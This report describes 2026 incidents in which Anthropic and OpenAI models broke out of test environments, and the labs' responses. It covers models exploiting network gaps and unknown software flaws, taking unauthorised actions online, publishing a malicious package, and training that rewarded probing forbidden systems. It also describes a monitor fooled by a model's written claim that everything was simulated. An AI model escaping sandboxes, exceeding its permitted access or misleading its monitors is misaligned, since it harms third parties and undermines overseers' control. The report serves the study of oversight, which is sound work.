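Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and had pre-release models try to break out of its isolation software, so that engineers could fix the weaknesses the models found.

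Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that it also follows itself. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should check the configuration before each evaluation. Before testing begins, they should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirm that every challenge has a solution. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. Outside cyber testing resumed on these terms.

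These practices move some human work to the start of a test, when people can feasibly watch one model attack one sandbox for a day, rather than thousands of runs. But a supervised trial can't catch failures that occur only after it ends, and one of Claude's targets failed a full day into its run, so continuous monitoring is still necessary.

OpenAI is taking similar measures. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with tighter network limits, and it is developing tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly. It is extending chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every use of a model with access to tools. It is also building a way to shut down whole classes of evaluation quickly.

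The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default, but it would have helped that day only if OpenAI's system had ranked the alert as severe enough to page staff.

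Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 4.2 full-time staff, each working 40 of the week's 168 hours. On-call cover takes less staff time because people can do other work or sleep, but each of the three teams still needs someone available who understands the tests and has the authority to stop them. OpenAI has not published how many people it assigned to this or to the other measures, and it was reorganising its preparedness work in the same weeks.

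Anthropic says it temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security effort that began in April, before it knew of any of the incidents. ITPro, however, presented the assignment as one of the company's responses to them. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

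The 150 engineers were ten times the last known headcount of the Frontier Red Team, so Anthropic can evidently move a lot of people. But the figure doesn't show where staff went after July, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparable one that does.

### Configuration errors and too little supervision

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were mainly operational failures. If so, the remedy is better engineering, which a modest number of people could provide. Claude didn't have to break out because the connection was open, and it used basic techniques against its victims. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

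Network misconfiguration explains the break-ins better than it explains the delay in noticing them. Anthropic had transcripts of the January break-in for about seven months without anyone recognising what they showed. The OpenAI incident is also harder to attribute to misconfiguration, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software around them and found a new way out within two days of OpenAI rebuilding the server.

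The clearest evidence that automation had outpaced supervision comes from training, where Anthropic teaches its models in test-like environments. By spring 2026, the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and faults built up faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month, during which it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix.

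Hiring more reviewers would have shortened that queue, but the number of reviewers was only part of the problem. Some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed genuine issues as false alarms, and OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June. In both cases, a person looked at a correct warning and let the work continue.

The models' behaviour also contributed. In September, Anthropic revised its July explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

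Its researchers reran parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package. In the reruns, the model judged only 1% of what its tools returned to be signs of a real system, according to SC Media. Separate copies of the model, shown the same material without the history of the task, judged 79% of it to be real. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, but it stopped when the researchers told it unambiguously that the internet was real.

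A sealed sandbox makes such behaviour less dangerous, but some tests need the internet. In August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Better configuration also would not have corrected what OpenAI's models had learned in training. OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded its models for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the main model in the attack.

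The same behaviour can defeat the monitors meant to catch it. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In the incident involving an internal research model, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if that model hadn't written about it. Neither including nor removing the reasoning would have worked in both cases, so the monitors need red-teaming as well.

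Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both companies improved their monitoring after studying what had gone wrong, so these results are weak evidence that the monitoring will catch a different incident.

Newer models may need the monitors less often. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. But Anthropic's tests before the incidents had not revealed misalignment this severe, because nobody had thought to combine an impossible hacking task with mixed signals about whether the environment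 was real.

METR has agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to staff and transcripts. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI set. No findings are known so far. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the use of AI to speed up the company's research and is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes. METR may be able to establish whose job it was to check the connection, which Anthropic has so far explained only as a misunderstanding.
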